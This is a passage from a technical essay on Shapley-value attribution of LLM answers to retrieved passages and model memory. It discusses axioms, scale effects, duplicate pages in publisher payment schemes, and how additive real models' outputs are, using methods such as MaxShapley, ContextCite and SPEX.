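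MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than the exact calculation did on HotPotQA and MS MARCO. This is possible because both methods give exact Shapley values, but for different games. The exact calculation uses the judge's inconsistent grades for whole answers, while MaxShapley uses narrower judgments about single key points. A Kendall's tau below 1 between the two methods therefore reflects their different score functions as well as noise, rather than approximation error in the usual sense.

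The choice of key points also affects the results. In a test on 30 questions from each dataset, removing the filter for repetitive key points raised the Jaccard index from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQUE, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 on HotPotQA and from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. On 2,417 MuSiQUE questions with the original labels, the average index was above 0.70, but it was lower for questions that took three or more steps of reasoning.

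MaxShapley cannot represent a question that needs both of two passages, because in its game a passage never adds more value when another is present. It works around this by splitting the reasoning into key points. One test question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. If each of two passages fully supports one key point, each scores 0.5 on its own, although neither is enough to answer the question. The credits are still 0.5 each, as they would be in a game that required both passages. But anyone who used MaxShapley's scores to predict the effect of deleting one passage would wrongly expect half an answer to remain.

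The method also measures how well a passage supports the answer. It doesn't test what the model would write without that passage, so a passage can get full credit for a fact already in the model's memory.

### Can a single answer do without additivity?

Naudot and colleagues leave the axiom out of their analysis. They say that linearity, a slightly stronger version of additivity, has "no operational role" in their work because they never combine games. This is true of their calculations, which apply the Shapley formula to one game at a time, but the axiom is also part of the reason for choosing that formula.

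*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a rule that satisfies the other axioms without additivity. The rule gives nothing to players who never change the score and divides the total equally among the rest. Suppose again that passage A scores 0.2, passage B scores 0.4 and the two together score 0.8. The Shapley value gives them 0.3 and 0.5, while this rule gives them 0.4 each. With ten passages, one that slightly changed a single coalition's score would get as much credit as the main source.

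*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that we can rule out such alternatives by applying the axioms only to the game's own subgames and to the games we get by adding and subtracting them. A subgame keeps the original scores but ignores some of the players. The earlier derivation of 0.3 and 0.5 from the axioms used only such games, since subtracting the A-only and B-only subgames from the full game leaves the extra 0.2 that needs both passages.

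A program that explains one answer never has to add games together. But the claim that the Shapley value is the only fair way to divide credit for that answer still depends on additivity or a substitute for it.

### Is the axiom reasonable?

In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa found additivity harder to accept than Shapley's other conditions because people may not play a combined game as if it were two separate ones. The combined game has its own structure and may lead to different outcomes, so its value to a player need not be the sum of the two separate values. They saw this as a flaw in the Shapley value but had no alternative to suggest.

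Negotiating over two questions at the same time can settle a dispute that has no solution on its own. When either publisher's passage is enough to answer a question, each publisher could claim the full score of 1, so no division satisfies both and the core is empty. If they also negotiate over a second question that needs both passages, they have a total of 2 to divide, and giving each publisher 1 satisfies both.

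This objection matters more for payments than for explanations, because publishers can bargain over many questions at once and a search company that pays them may have to take that into account. Explaining an answer involves no bargaining, and when we add the scores for two tokens, both come from the same runs of the model and their sum is the score for the two tokens together.

Kumar and colleagues repeat, from a later textbook, Luce and Raiffa's complaint that additivity is "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Kumar and colleagues studied features, the separate inputs to a machine-learning model, such as a person's age or income. They argue that the sum of two games has little meaning in that setting, and that the axiom suits models that are sums. If a model adds up independent features, each multiplied by a coefficient βᵢ, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]),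 the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. This fits most people's idea of importance.

Their counterexample is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. A coalition's score is the model's expected output when only the features in that coalition are known, so the score is zero unless every feature is known. If three features have values of 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature gets a third of it, regardless of its value.

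This example is not good evidence against additivity. All three features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency require equal credits with or without additivity. The score function discards the information about each feature's size, and no rule that uses only the scores can recover it. Kumar and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that a sum of games needs a meaning. It has one for tokens and key points, but this has to be shown for each new use.

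### Young's derivation without additivity

H. P. Young's 1985 theorem derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity, which means that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its credit must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, gives an early version of the proof.

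It follows that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must get the same credit in both, and the proof needs only this weaker requirement. For the passages that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the argument runs as follows:

1. Remove B's separate 0.4 from the game. A now scores 0.2, B scores 0 and the pair scores 0.4. A still adds 0.2 when it arrives first and 0.4 when it arrives second, so its credit cannot change.
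2. Remove A's separate 0.2 as well, so that only the pair scores, with 0.2. B adds 0 when first and 0.2 when second, just as it did after step 1, so its credit is the same as after step 1. By symmetry and efficiency, that credit is 0.1.
3. Go back to the game after step 1. B gets 0.1 of the 0.4 there, which leaves 0.3 for A. A must also get 0.3 in the original game, and B gets the remaining 0.5.

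The argument never involves adding credits from different games. Young's proof extends it to any number of players by removing one such piece at a time, and additivity then follows.

Applied to retrieval, Young's requirement means that a publisher's credit should depend only on what its own page adds. The equal division described by Kumar and colleagues fails this test. Suppose B's publisher improves its page, which raises the score by 0.4 whenever B is present. A adds the same as before, but its credit under equal division rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while its Shapley value stays at 0.3. By Young's theorem, every rule other than the Shapley value that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must sometimes change a publisher's credit when what its page adds has not changed. This includes the version of the least core that Harris and colleagues propose.

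Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore also reject efficiency, symmetry or Young's requirement. A supporter of the core might dispute Young's requirement, wanting a page's credit to depend on whether competing pages are enough without it. But the requirement is easier to argue about than the sum of two games, and Young considers it much weaker than additivity and the null-player axiom combined.

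Basteck and Huettner (2023) keep efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom but offer another replacement for additivity. They require that no group can raise its members' total credit by shifting value among its subgroups or by lowering its own value. Again, only the Shapley value meets all these requirements. This may appeal to a search company worried that publishers with several pages will try to manipulate their payments.

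### A change of scale can reverse the ranking

These derivations take the scores as given. Young's requirement compares marginal contributions, which are differences between scores, and a nonlinear change of scale alters those differences. Taking the logarithm of every probability leaves the ranking of coalitions unchanged, but it can change which passage gets more credit.

In the earlier game where the players are passage A, passage B and the model's memory, M, we assume we could measure the probability of an answer for all eight coalitions. Passage A might name the version of pandas a program uses, which helps only a model that remembers that version's commands. Passage B might contain a vague hint about the answer.

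| Coalition | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| A | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| B | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| M | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| A, B | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| A, M | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| B, M | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| A, B, M | 0.95 | −0.05 |

| Score | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.258 | 0.153 | 0.528 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.635 | 1.583 | 2.336 |

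A gets more credit than B on the probability scale, but B gets more than twice as much as A on the logarithmic scale. The main cause is B's effect without memory, where it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10. This adds only 0.09 to the probability, but it is a tenfold increase, so it adds 2.30 to the log probability, slightly more than the rise from 0.10 to 0.95 does. B comes before memory in half of the orders, so this effect contributes 0.045 to B's credit on the probability scale and 1.15 on the logarithmic scale.

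Both calculations are correct and satisfy all four axioms. Probability credits split the increase in how often the model would give the answer, while logarithmic credits split the factor by which the answer became more likely.

A reversal like this needs at least three players. With two, the difference between their credits is always v(A) − v(B), and a change of scale that keeps the scores in order cannot change its sign. If memory is only the starting point, the game above has just two players, and A leads on both scales, by 0.60 to 0.30 in probability and by 1.67 to 1.27 in logarithms. A's share of the credit still falls, from 67% in probability to 57% in logarithms. With three or more passages, treating memory as the starting point does not rule out a reversal. If M were a third passage instead of memory, the eight scores and the reversal would be the same.

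### Which changes of scale are safe

Multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies every credit by the same constant, so the shares stay the same. Adding a constant to every score can change the shares. *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games* (Pekeč, 1996) gives the example of two companies worth $1 million and $2 million that would be worth $5 million if they merged. The Shapley value gives the smaller company 40% of the merged one. If the government then abolishes a license fee of $1 million per company, each of the three values rises by $1 million, to $2 million, $3 million and $6 million, and the smaller company's share rises to 41.7%.

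The share changes because the empty coalition stays at zero while the value of every other coalition goes up. In retrieval, the empty coalition's value is the closed-book score. Adding the same constant to every score, including the closed-book score, doesn't change the shares because every marginal contribution stays the same. A program that sets v(∅) to zero without subtracting its original value from the other scores can change the shares.

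Pekeč considers the Shapley value more robust than the core or the nucleolus in this respect. Those two rules don't take the empty coalition into account, so including it does not protect them. In the merger example, the smaller company can receive between 20% and 60% under the core before the fee ends, and between 33% and 50% afterwards. A contract that gives it 30% would therefore stop being acceptable when the fee ends. Anyone who applies the core to retrieval should subtract the closed-book score first.

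Any rule that gives the same division after every change that preserves the order of the scores is too crude to be useful. Pekeč argues this by counting. A two-player game has three scores, one for each player and one for the pair, and three scores can be ranked in only 13 ways, including ties. A rule that used only the ranking could give at most 13 different divisions across all two-player games. With three players there are 47,293 rankings, which is still finite. A rule that responds smoothly to the scores must therefore depend on their scale, so replacing the Shapley value with another such rule would not remove the problem.

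The right scale depends on what the credits are for. Logarithms suit a token-by-token explanation of an answer, because the credits for the tokens add up to the credit for the whole answer. Probabilities may suit a payment scheme better if each correct answer is worth the same amount of money, because going from 1 to 11 correct answers in a hundred is then worth as much as going from 80 to 90.

Grades from a judge model are the hardest to justify. In MaxShapley's instructions, a score of 0.3 means minimal support, 0.7 substantial support and 1.0 complete support, but these numbers have no natural unit. If one passage gives minimal support to a key point and another gives substantial support, their credits are 0.15 and 0.55, so the weaker passage gets 21% of the total. If the instructions had set minimal support at 0.1, the weaker passage would get 7% and its publisher would lose two thirds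 of the payment, even though the judge's assessment of each passage had not changed.

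## Does equal treatment suit duplicates, prompt order and memory?

The symmetry axiom gives two passages equal credit if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's score. This holds on any scale, although a change of scale can reverse the ranking of other passages. The axiom depends only on the scores, not on who published a passage, whether it is a copy, or whether one of the players is the model's memory.

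With ten passages, two of them meet the condition for equal credit only if 256 pairs of scores are equal, one pair for each coalition that contains neither passage. When the scores do differ, the Shapley value determines how far apart the credits are:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})], summed over all coalitions S without i and j.

The fractions add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the differences between the paired scores. No coalition in the formula contains both players.

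The sliding window that Naudot and colleagues use to save runs does break the axiom. In their example, the prompt scores 1 with only players a and b or only b and c, 2 with all four players, and 0 otherwise. Players a and c are interchangeable, but a window of two gives a credit of 1 to a and 0.75 to c, because c also shares a window with d. (Their printed credits are 1/2 and 1/4, because they leave out the players outside the window, which their algorithm keeps in the prompt. Symmetry fails either way.)

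### The same passages in a different order

Nematov and colleagues tested near-duplicates with a question about the traditional greeting in Blimpton, a fictional place. Passages A and B both describe touching elbows while saying "Flurp be with you". They put A and B at the top of the prompt, above eight passages that did not answer the question, and ran Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with A and B in both orders. Each got more credit when it came first.

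This breaks no axiom, because symmetry compares players within one game and each order defines a separate game. The model's answer changed with the order and echoed the wording of whichever passage came first. The score is the log-probability of that saved answer, so the passage with the matching wording raises the score more.

Suppose that when passage A comes first, the log-probability rises by 10 with A alone, by 6 with B alone and by 10 with both. The Shapley value then gives A 7 and B 3. If putting B first swaps the two separate scores, A gets 3 and B gets 7. A and B don't meet the condition for equal credit in either game.

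The change of answer may explain the whole reversal. The formula for φ_A − φ_B uses only prompts that contain exactly one of the two passages. A and B were adjacent, so swapping them leaves those prompts unchanged, as long as the program closes the gap when it deletes a passage. With the same saved answer, the difference between their credits would be the same in both orders. Nematov and colleagues also report a position bias for their question about the fictional loom, but the printed answers there are identical in both orders, so that bias would need another cause, such as labels that keep each passage's original number.

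Position can affect how much credit two copies of a passage get when other passages stand between them. Suppose A and B are identical, with A at the top of the prompt, B at the bottom, and an irrelevant passage C between them. Each copy scores 0.8 alone. A and C together score 0.9, while B and C together score 0.7. The two copies together score 0.9 with or without C, and C alone scores 0. The Shapley value gives A 0.5, B 0.4 and C nothing. A gets more credit than B because the model makes more use of it when C is present.

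Patel and colleagues tested how passage order affects MaxShapley, their method based on key points. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 30 MuSiQUE questions with exactly two relevant passages each. The Jaccard index, which measured agreement with human labels, was 0.12 higher when the relevant passages came first than when all the passages were in random order. Going from one correct pick to two on five or six questions would produce about the same gap. The test is small and doesn't measure the credit that identical texts receive.

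### Averaging over prompt orders

Patel and colleagues now shuffle the passages before each call to the model, so that no source consistently benefits from its position. The credits then measure each passage's average contribution across different orders, rather than its contribution in the prompt that produced the answer.

A developer investigating a bad answer needs the original prompt order, because a misleading passage may have caused the error only by coming first. Averaging over prompt orders suits payments better, since publishers don't choose where their pages go in the prompt. A search company's ranking might justify using the original order for payments if it puts better pages first, but not when two pages are identical.

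If a passage's credits are averaged over several prompt orders, the result equals its credit in a single game that uses the average scores, by the additivity axiom. In the example with C between two copies, averaging the credits from the original prompt and from one with A and B swapped gives each copy 0.45. The saved answer must stay the same across orders. If the model writes a new answer for each order, as it did for Blimpton, the average mixes credits for different texts.

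Six passages form 64 sets, or coalitions, but 1,957 ordered lists, so a program usually has to sample. In a test on ten questions, Patel and colleagues found that storing a score for each order used three times as many tokens as storing one for each set. With one score per set, the program keeps the score from whichever order it tried first, so identical copies of a passage can still get slightly different credits by chance.

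### Copies and the gain from copying

Two exact copies that the model uses equally well meet the condition for equal treatment. If either is enough for the answer, each gets 1/2 of the credit, although a developer could delete either one without loss. Lei You (2026) makes this point about two identical AI models in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* and concludes that the Shapley value shares rewards but does not detect redundancy. In an experiment with a strong model, its clone and a specialist, the clone received a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, even though the specialist was the hardest to replace.

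Giving both copies zero credit, as leave-one-out does, would also mislead. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that anyone who then dropped both documents would lose all the value they provide. Giving each copy half the credit is a reasonable way to pay two publishers who independently supplied the same fact.

Equal treatment becomes a problem when one publisher controls the number of copies. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who get 1/2 each. If seller A adds a copy, the three equal players get 1/3 each, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, even though the buyer gains nothing from the extra copy. The paper concludes that Shapley's idea of fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can replicate freely.

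*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a more general result for games in which a player never adds more to a coalition after others have joined it, and extra copies add nothing. Each copy raises the copier's total Shapley value, which approaches what the copier could score alone. Suppose page A scores 0.8, page B scores 0.6 and the two together score 0.9. With one copy of each page, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.35. With two copies of A in the prompt, A's publisher gets 0.63, and with nine it gets 0.75. As copies of A are added, B's credit falls toward 0.1, which is what B adds when A is already in the prompt.

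The same paper finds that the Banzhaf value resists copying. This rule averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. It doesn't satisfy efficiency, so the credits need not add up to the score. The table shows the credits under both rules when any single page is enough for the full score of 1.

| Pages from publisher A | Shapley: A, B | Banzhaf: A, B | Banzhaf rescaled to 1: A, B |
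|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 3/4, 1/4 |

Copying never increases A's absolute credit under the Banzhaf value, but B loses more credit than A does. If a search company rescales the credits to divide a fixed budget, A regains the full benefit of copying.

Changing the score function can also help. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which one party had images of the digits 0 and 8 and another had images of 2 and 8. The second party added up to four copies of its data. When the score was the trained classifier's accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with each copy and the honest party's fell. With a score function designed to resist copying, the copier's combined value equaled the honest party's.

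The Shapley value gives little credit to each of many similar documents, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that it penalizes redundancy. But a publisher cares about the total credit for all its documents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also argue that manipulation is hard because search companies keep their retrieval methods secret. But someone copying a page that the system already retrieves needs to know little about those methods, because the copy should match the question about as well as the original.

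### Grouping similar passages

Ye and Yoganarasimhan's own method, Cluster Shapley, treats groups of similar documents as players. Its main purpose is to save computation:

1. An embedding model converts each document into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The algorithm groups the documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen limit.
3. It joins the text of each group into one long document and calculates Shapley values with the groups as players.
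4. It divides each group's credit equally among its documents.

The test used reviews of 24 Amazon products, with two questions per product and eight reviews per question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarized each subset of the reviews and graded the summary from 0 to 10. Each grade was the average of four attempts. For each question, the exact calculation needed 255 summaries and cost about $1.30.

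For a question about the quality of a wireless controller, a tight limit produced six groups, which reduced the number of summaries to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price but gave few details about quality had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53. The algorithm put them in the same group and gave each 0.58.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Cost relative to exact calculation |
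|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.328 | 157.86% | about 0 |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.337 | 31.93% | about 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.70 | 0.231 | 26.49% | 0.02 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.20 | 0.091 | 11.85% | 0.60 |
| Cluster Shapley, limit 0.01 | 0.038 | 7.47% | 0.77 |

The average review had an exact Shapley value of 1.084. The two simple splits have nearly the same absolute error, so the 158% for an equal split probably comes mostly from reviews whose exact value was close to zero. Cluster Shapley shows a real saving in the table, especially with loose groups.

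These errors measure the distance from the ordinary Shapley value, so a method with an error of zero would also reproduce the gain from copying. The grouping can remove that gain or preserve it. Suppose any one of three pages is enough: A, its copy A′ and a page B from another publisher. If A and A′ form one group and B another, each group gets 1/2 and the copy earns nothing extra. If B is so similar that all three pages form one group, each page gets 1/3 and A's publisher gets 2/3. The search company could prevent this gain by splitting each group's credit by publisher instead of by page.

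The Owen value offers a more principled way to use groups, which game theorists call unions. It averages marginal contributions over the orders in which the members of each union arrive one directly after another. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) explains that two conditions replace ordinary symmetry. Players who contribute equally within a union get equal credit, and so do unions that contribute equally when each acts as a single player.

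If each publisher forms a union, the Owen value gives B 1/2 and splits the other 1/2 between A and A′, however many copies A's publisher adds. It also satisfies the null-player axiom. If A′ were a useless page instead of a copy, it would get nothing and A would get 1/2. Cluster Shapley would give A and A′ 1/4 each if it put them in the same group.

Grouping pages into unions by publisher can give too little credit to a publisher that supplies several useful pages. Suppose an answer needs three different pages, two from one publisher and one from another. The ordinary Shapley value gives the publishers 2/3 and 1/3, but the Owen value gives them 1/2 each. The first publisher would get more credit by registering its two pages under separate names, and a copier would evade the rule in the same way.

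### When repetition is useful

A second source for the same fact can make an answer more reliable, as when two reporters independently confirm a disputed claim. Patel and colleagues' variant of MaxShapley rewards such corroboration, but they warn that the reward can mislead when the passages are copies, syndicated articles or light rewrites of the same evidence.

When each extra supporting passage adds half as much as the first, two publishers with one page each get 0.75 apiece, as calculated earlier. If one of them adds a copy of its page, the total score rises from 1.5 to 2, and that publisher gets 1.33. The other publisher's credit falls to 0.67, although its page confirms the fact as well as before.

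Patel and colleagues suggest removing duplicates, grouping sources or capping the reward. A cap limits the total but still lets the copier take two of the three equal shares. Counting independent sources instead of pages would solve the problem. However, two differently worded articles may rely on the same press release, and neither the Shapley value nor the similarity of the texts can reveal that.

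### Memory and a passage that each suffice

Suppose the model can answer a question equally well from its memory, M, alone or from passage A alone. Let w(∅) = 0 and w(M) = w(A) = w(MA) = 1. If memory is a player, symmetry gives M and A 1/2 each, but if memory is the starting point, A gets 0 because it adds nothing to M.

The case for 1/2 is that either source could have supplied the answer, and the scores give no reason to prefer one. A credit of 0 would also make a page's value depend on what the model had learned beforehand. Suppose a publisher's page gets a credit of 1 today because the model doesn't know the fact. If the next version learns the fact from that page in training, the page gets no credit for retrieval, even though the question, the page and the answer are the same. The publisher would in effect lose income because its page was used in training.

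The argument for giving the passage 0 credit is the one made earlier for starting from memory, that the search company has no reason to pay for a passage that doesn't improve the answer. Two copies of a passage are a different case, because the company can drop either copy but can't drop the model's memory and keep the same product.

The scores don't contain this difference, so a rule that satisfies symmetry cannot use it. The equal split also depends on w(A) = 1. Ordinary runs cannot produce this score, and an error in estimating it would break the equality that the axiom requires.

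### Weights

Shapley introduced a weighted version of the value in his 1953 doctoral thesis, for players who differ in ways the scores don't show. This version gives each player a weight and divides each coalition's Harsanyi dividend among its members in proportion to their weights. If all the weights are equal, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

A larger weight doesn't always bring more credit. Suppose memory has a weight of 3 and the passage a weight of 1. If the answer needs both, the pair has a dividend of 1, so memory gets 3/4 and the passage 1/4. If either alone is enough, the single dividends are 1 each and the pair's dividend is −1. Memory's share of that deduction is 3/4, so it ends up with 1/4 and the passage with 3/4.

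The weighted Shapley value also averages over orders of arrival, but some orders are more likely than others. The last player to arrive is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, then the second to last is chosen the same way from those who remain, and so on. If memory has a weight of 3 and the other weights sum to 1, memory arrives last three times out of four. Arriving late earns a player more credit when sources complement each other and less when they overlap.

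| How often memory arrives before the passage | Passage's credit if either is enough | Passage's credit if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A quarter of the time (weights 3 and 1) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The top row matches the result when memory is the starting point, so that result is the limit as memory's weight approaches zero. No row favors the passage on both kinds of question.

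If publishers form unions and are weighted by their number of pages, a publisher with two of three necessary pages would again get 2/3 instead of 1/2. But a publisher with two of three identical pages would get only 1/3, so it would lose money by adding a copy.

Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, give axioms that lead to weighted values but do not determine the weights. They suggest choosing the weights by considering factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. A publisher may have bargaining power, but a model's memory does not bargain, so its weight would have to be based on the bargaining power of the company that owns the model or on an argument about what the credits are for.

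### Choosing the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop symmetry more directly. They let the user assign any probability p(π) to each order:

φᵢ = Σ p(π) · [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))], summed over all orders π.

The credits still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom. The precedence rule described earlier, which adds memory first, is one special case.

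Frye and colleagues designed the method for features that cause one another. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry splits the credit between them, but a user may want to give all of it to the cause. They tested the method on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status, sex went from receiving relatively little credit to receiving the most, although the model and its predictions had not changed. Sex helped predict several of the later features, and the new order gave it credit for the information it shared with them.

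Causal order is less clear for memory and passages. Training happens before retrieval, which suggests putting memory first and giving a redundant passage no credit. But the model may have learned the fact from the same web page that the search system later retrieved. If the page counts as the cause of the memory, it comes first and gets all the credit. Putting memory first is the right choice for measuring what the passage added to this prompt, while putting the page first is right for tracing where the knowledge came from.

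For copies, publication dates can at least show which page came first. Suppose A must arrive before its copy A′, while B can arrive at any time. The permitted orders are A, A′, B; A, B, A′; and B, A, A′. If they are equally likely, A arrives first in two of the three, so A's publisher still gets 2/3 when any one page is enough to answer the question. Requiring A′ to arrive after both A and B brings the split back to 1/2 each. The split therefore depends on the odds of the permitted orders as well as on which page is the copy.

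Frye and colleagues leave the practitioner to set those odds. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python that includes their method, likewise requires the user to specify at least a partial causal order. In a payment scheme, that user would probably be the search company, which has an interest in the result. The company would pay least for facts already in the model's memory if it put memory first, and least for passages that work only in combination with memory if it put memory last. Publishers would therefore want a contract that fixes the order before any questions are asked.

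## How far from additive are the answers of real models?

The additivity axiom holds for any scores, but credits are easier to use when the game is close to additive, because a passage's credit then predicts how the score will change if a developer deletes the passage. Measurements of how close real models come to this vary with the task and with what the researchers count as a good prediction.

### When a weighted sum predicts well

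ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, relies on a linear surrogate being accurate enough to explain an answer. It has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and choose a statement in the answer to explain.
2. Remove each source with a probability of one half and record the probability p that the model still gives the original statement. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
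3. Convert each probability to the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a constant and one weight per source to these numbers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The weights are the sources' scores.

The third step is there because a weighted sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where a probability has to stay. A game that is far from additive in probability can be additive on the logit scale, just as it can be on the logarithmic scale.

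The penalty in the fourth step lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sources matter for any one statement, which helps explain why weighted sums do well. If only one source matters, the game is additive. However, they counted a source as relevant only if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Two copies of the same sentence could both fail that test, so the count can miss redundancy.

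To test such scores, they use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A program removes random sets of sources and adds up the scores of those that remain. It then compares the order of these sums with the order of the model's actual probabilities, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Trinh and colleagues measured ContextCite's LDS on three open-weight models:

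| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA (questions on Wikipedia articles) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions (web search questions) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MS MARCO (web search passages) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

ContextCite does less well on HotpotQA than on TyDiQA. HotpotQA's multi-hop questions need facts from several documents, but the correlation of 0.87 there still looks high.

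### What a high rank correlation can hide

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose passages A and B score 0.01 and 0.02 alone and 1 together, so that nearly all of the value comes from combining them. In a second game, they score 0.8 and 0.9 alone and 0.95 together, because they mostly repeat each other. In both games, a weighted sum that gives B slightly more weight than A ranks all four coalitions correctly, and the LDS is 1.

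An additive model can get a high LDS even when the passages help only in combination. If an answer scores 1 with both passages and 0 otherwise, giving the two passages equal weights produces an LDS of 0.82 when the test uses each coalition equally often. Real scores have fewer ties than this example, so the comparison is rough, but the HotpotQA results of 0.77 to 0.87 don't rule out strong interactions.

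Trinh and colleagues also warn that LDS favors methods like ContextCite, which fit their scores to the same kind of random removals that the test uses. A method can do well on random removals and still be poor at choosing what to delete from a full prompt. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, LDS was 0.87 for ContextCite and 0.85 for AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, but deleting AttriBoT's top sentence lowered the log-probability about twice as much as deleting ContextCite's. In an additive game, exact versions of both methods would pick the same sentence. Approximation error must also contribute, because on Llama 3 8B deleting ContextCite's top sentence caused the larger drop, whereas exact leave-one-out always picks the sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop.

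A stricter test is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a method that predicts the average every time, and negative for anything worse. If an answer needs all k passages, the best weighted sum has an R² of k/(2ᵏ − 1) over all coalitions, which is 0.67 for two passages, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four. The figures are the same if any one of the k passages is enough.

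### Interactions measured on questions and reviews

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured R² in *SPEX* on 10,000 random removals per example. For HotpotQA, they used 100 questions and Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. They treated each sentence of the context as a player and scored the average log-probability per token of the original answer. The players were words in both the movie reviews, which a small classifier labeled as positive or not, and DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph.

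| Task and number of players | Weighted sum | Adding pairs | Adding triples | Adding groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – |
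| Movie reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – |

The dashes mark cases with too many groups to fit. For the shortest HotpotQA contexts, a weighted sum explains 38% of the variation, and interactions account for the rest. That is close to the 43% it would explain if an answer needed three particular sentences, the most that any of these questions required. But adding pairs would then raise R² to 0.86, and the measured value is only 0.63, so the real interactions are more complicated.

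These results conflict less with the LDS figures than they seem to. For a fitted weighted sum, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so an R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of 0.73. The two groups also used different models and scales, and Kang and colleagues replaced sentences with a placeholder instead of deleting them.

The table may overstate how much whole passages interact. If a question needs two sentences from the same passage, those sentences interact when each is a separate player. When the whole passage is one player, they always appear together, so their interaction is included in the passage's own score.

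Random removals also provide little evidence about the effect of small edits to a prompt. With ten passages, only 11 of the 1,024 coalitions contain nine or more. A weighted sum could predict those 11 badly and still have a high R², although they matter most to a developer who wants to delete a single passage.

SPEX searches for a small number of important interactions instead of fitting every possible group. Its R² was 0.87 on the shortest HotpotQA contexts and 0.63 on the longest. In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX needs more than 16,000 model runs per example, even for the shortest contexts.

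Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They trained decision trees to predict the model's scores and extracted the interactions from the trees. They tested HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, along with DROP, movie reviews and image captions. Across the four tasks, the method's faithfulness, measured by R², was on average about 15% to 25% higher than that of a weighted sum. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving while the weighted sum stopped, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the gap.

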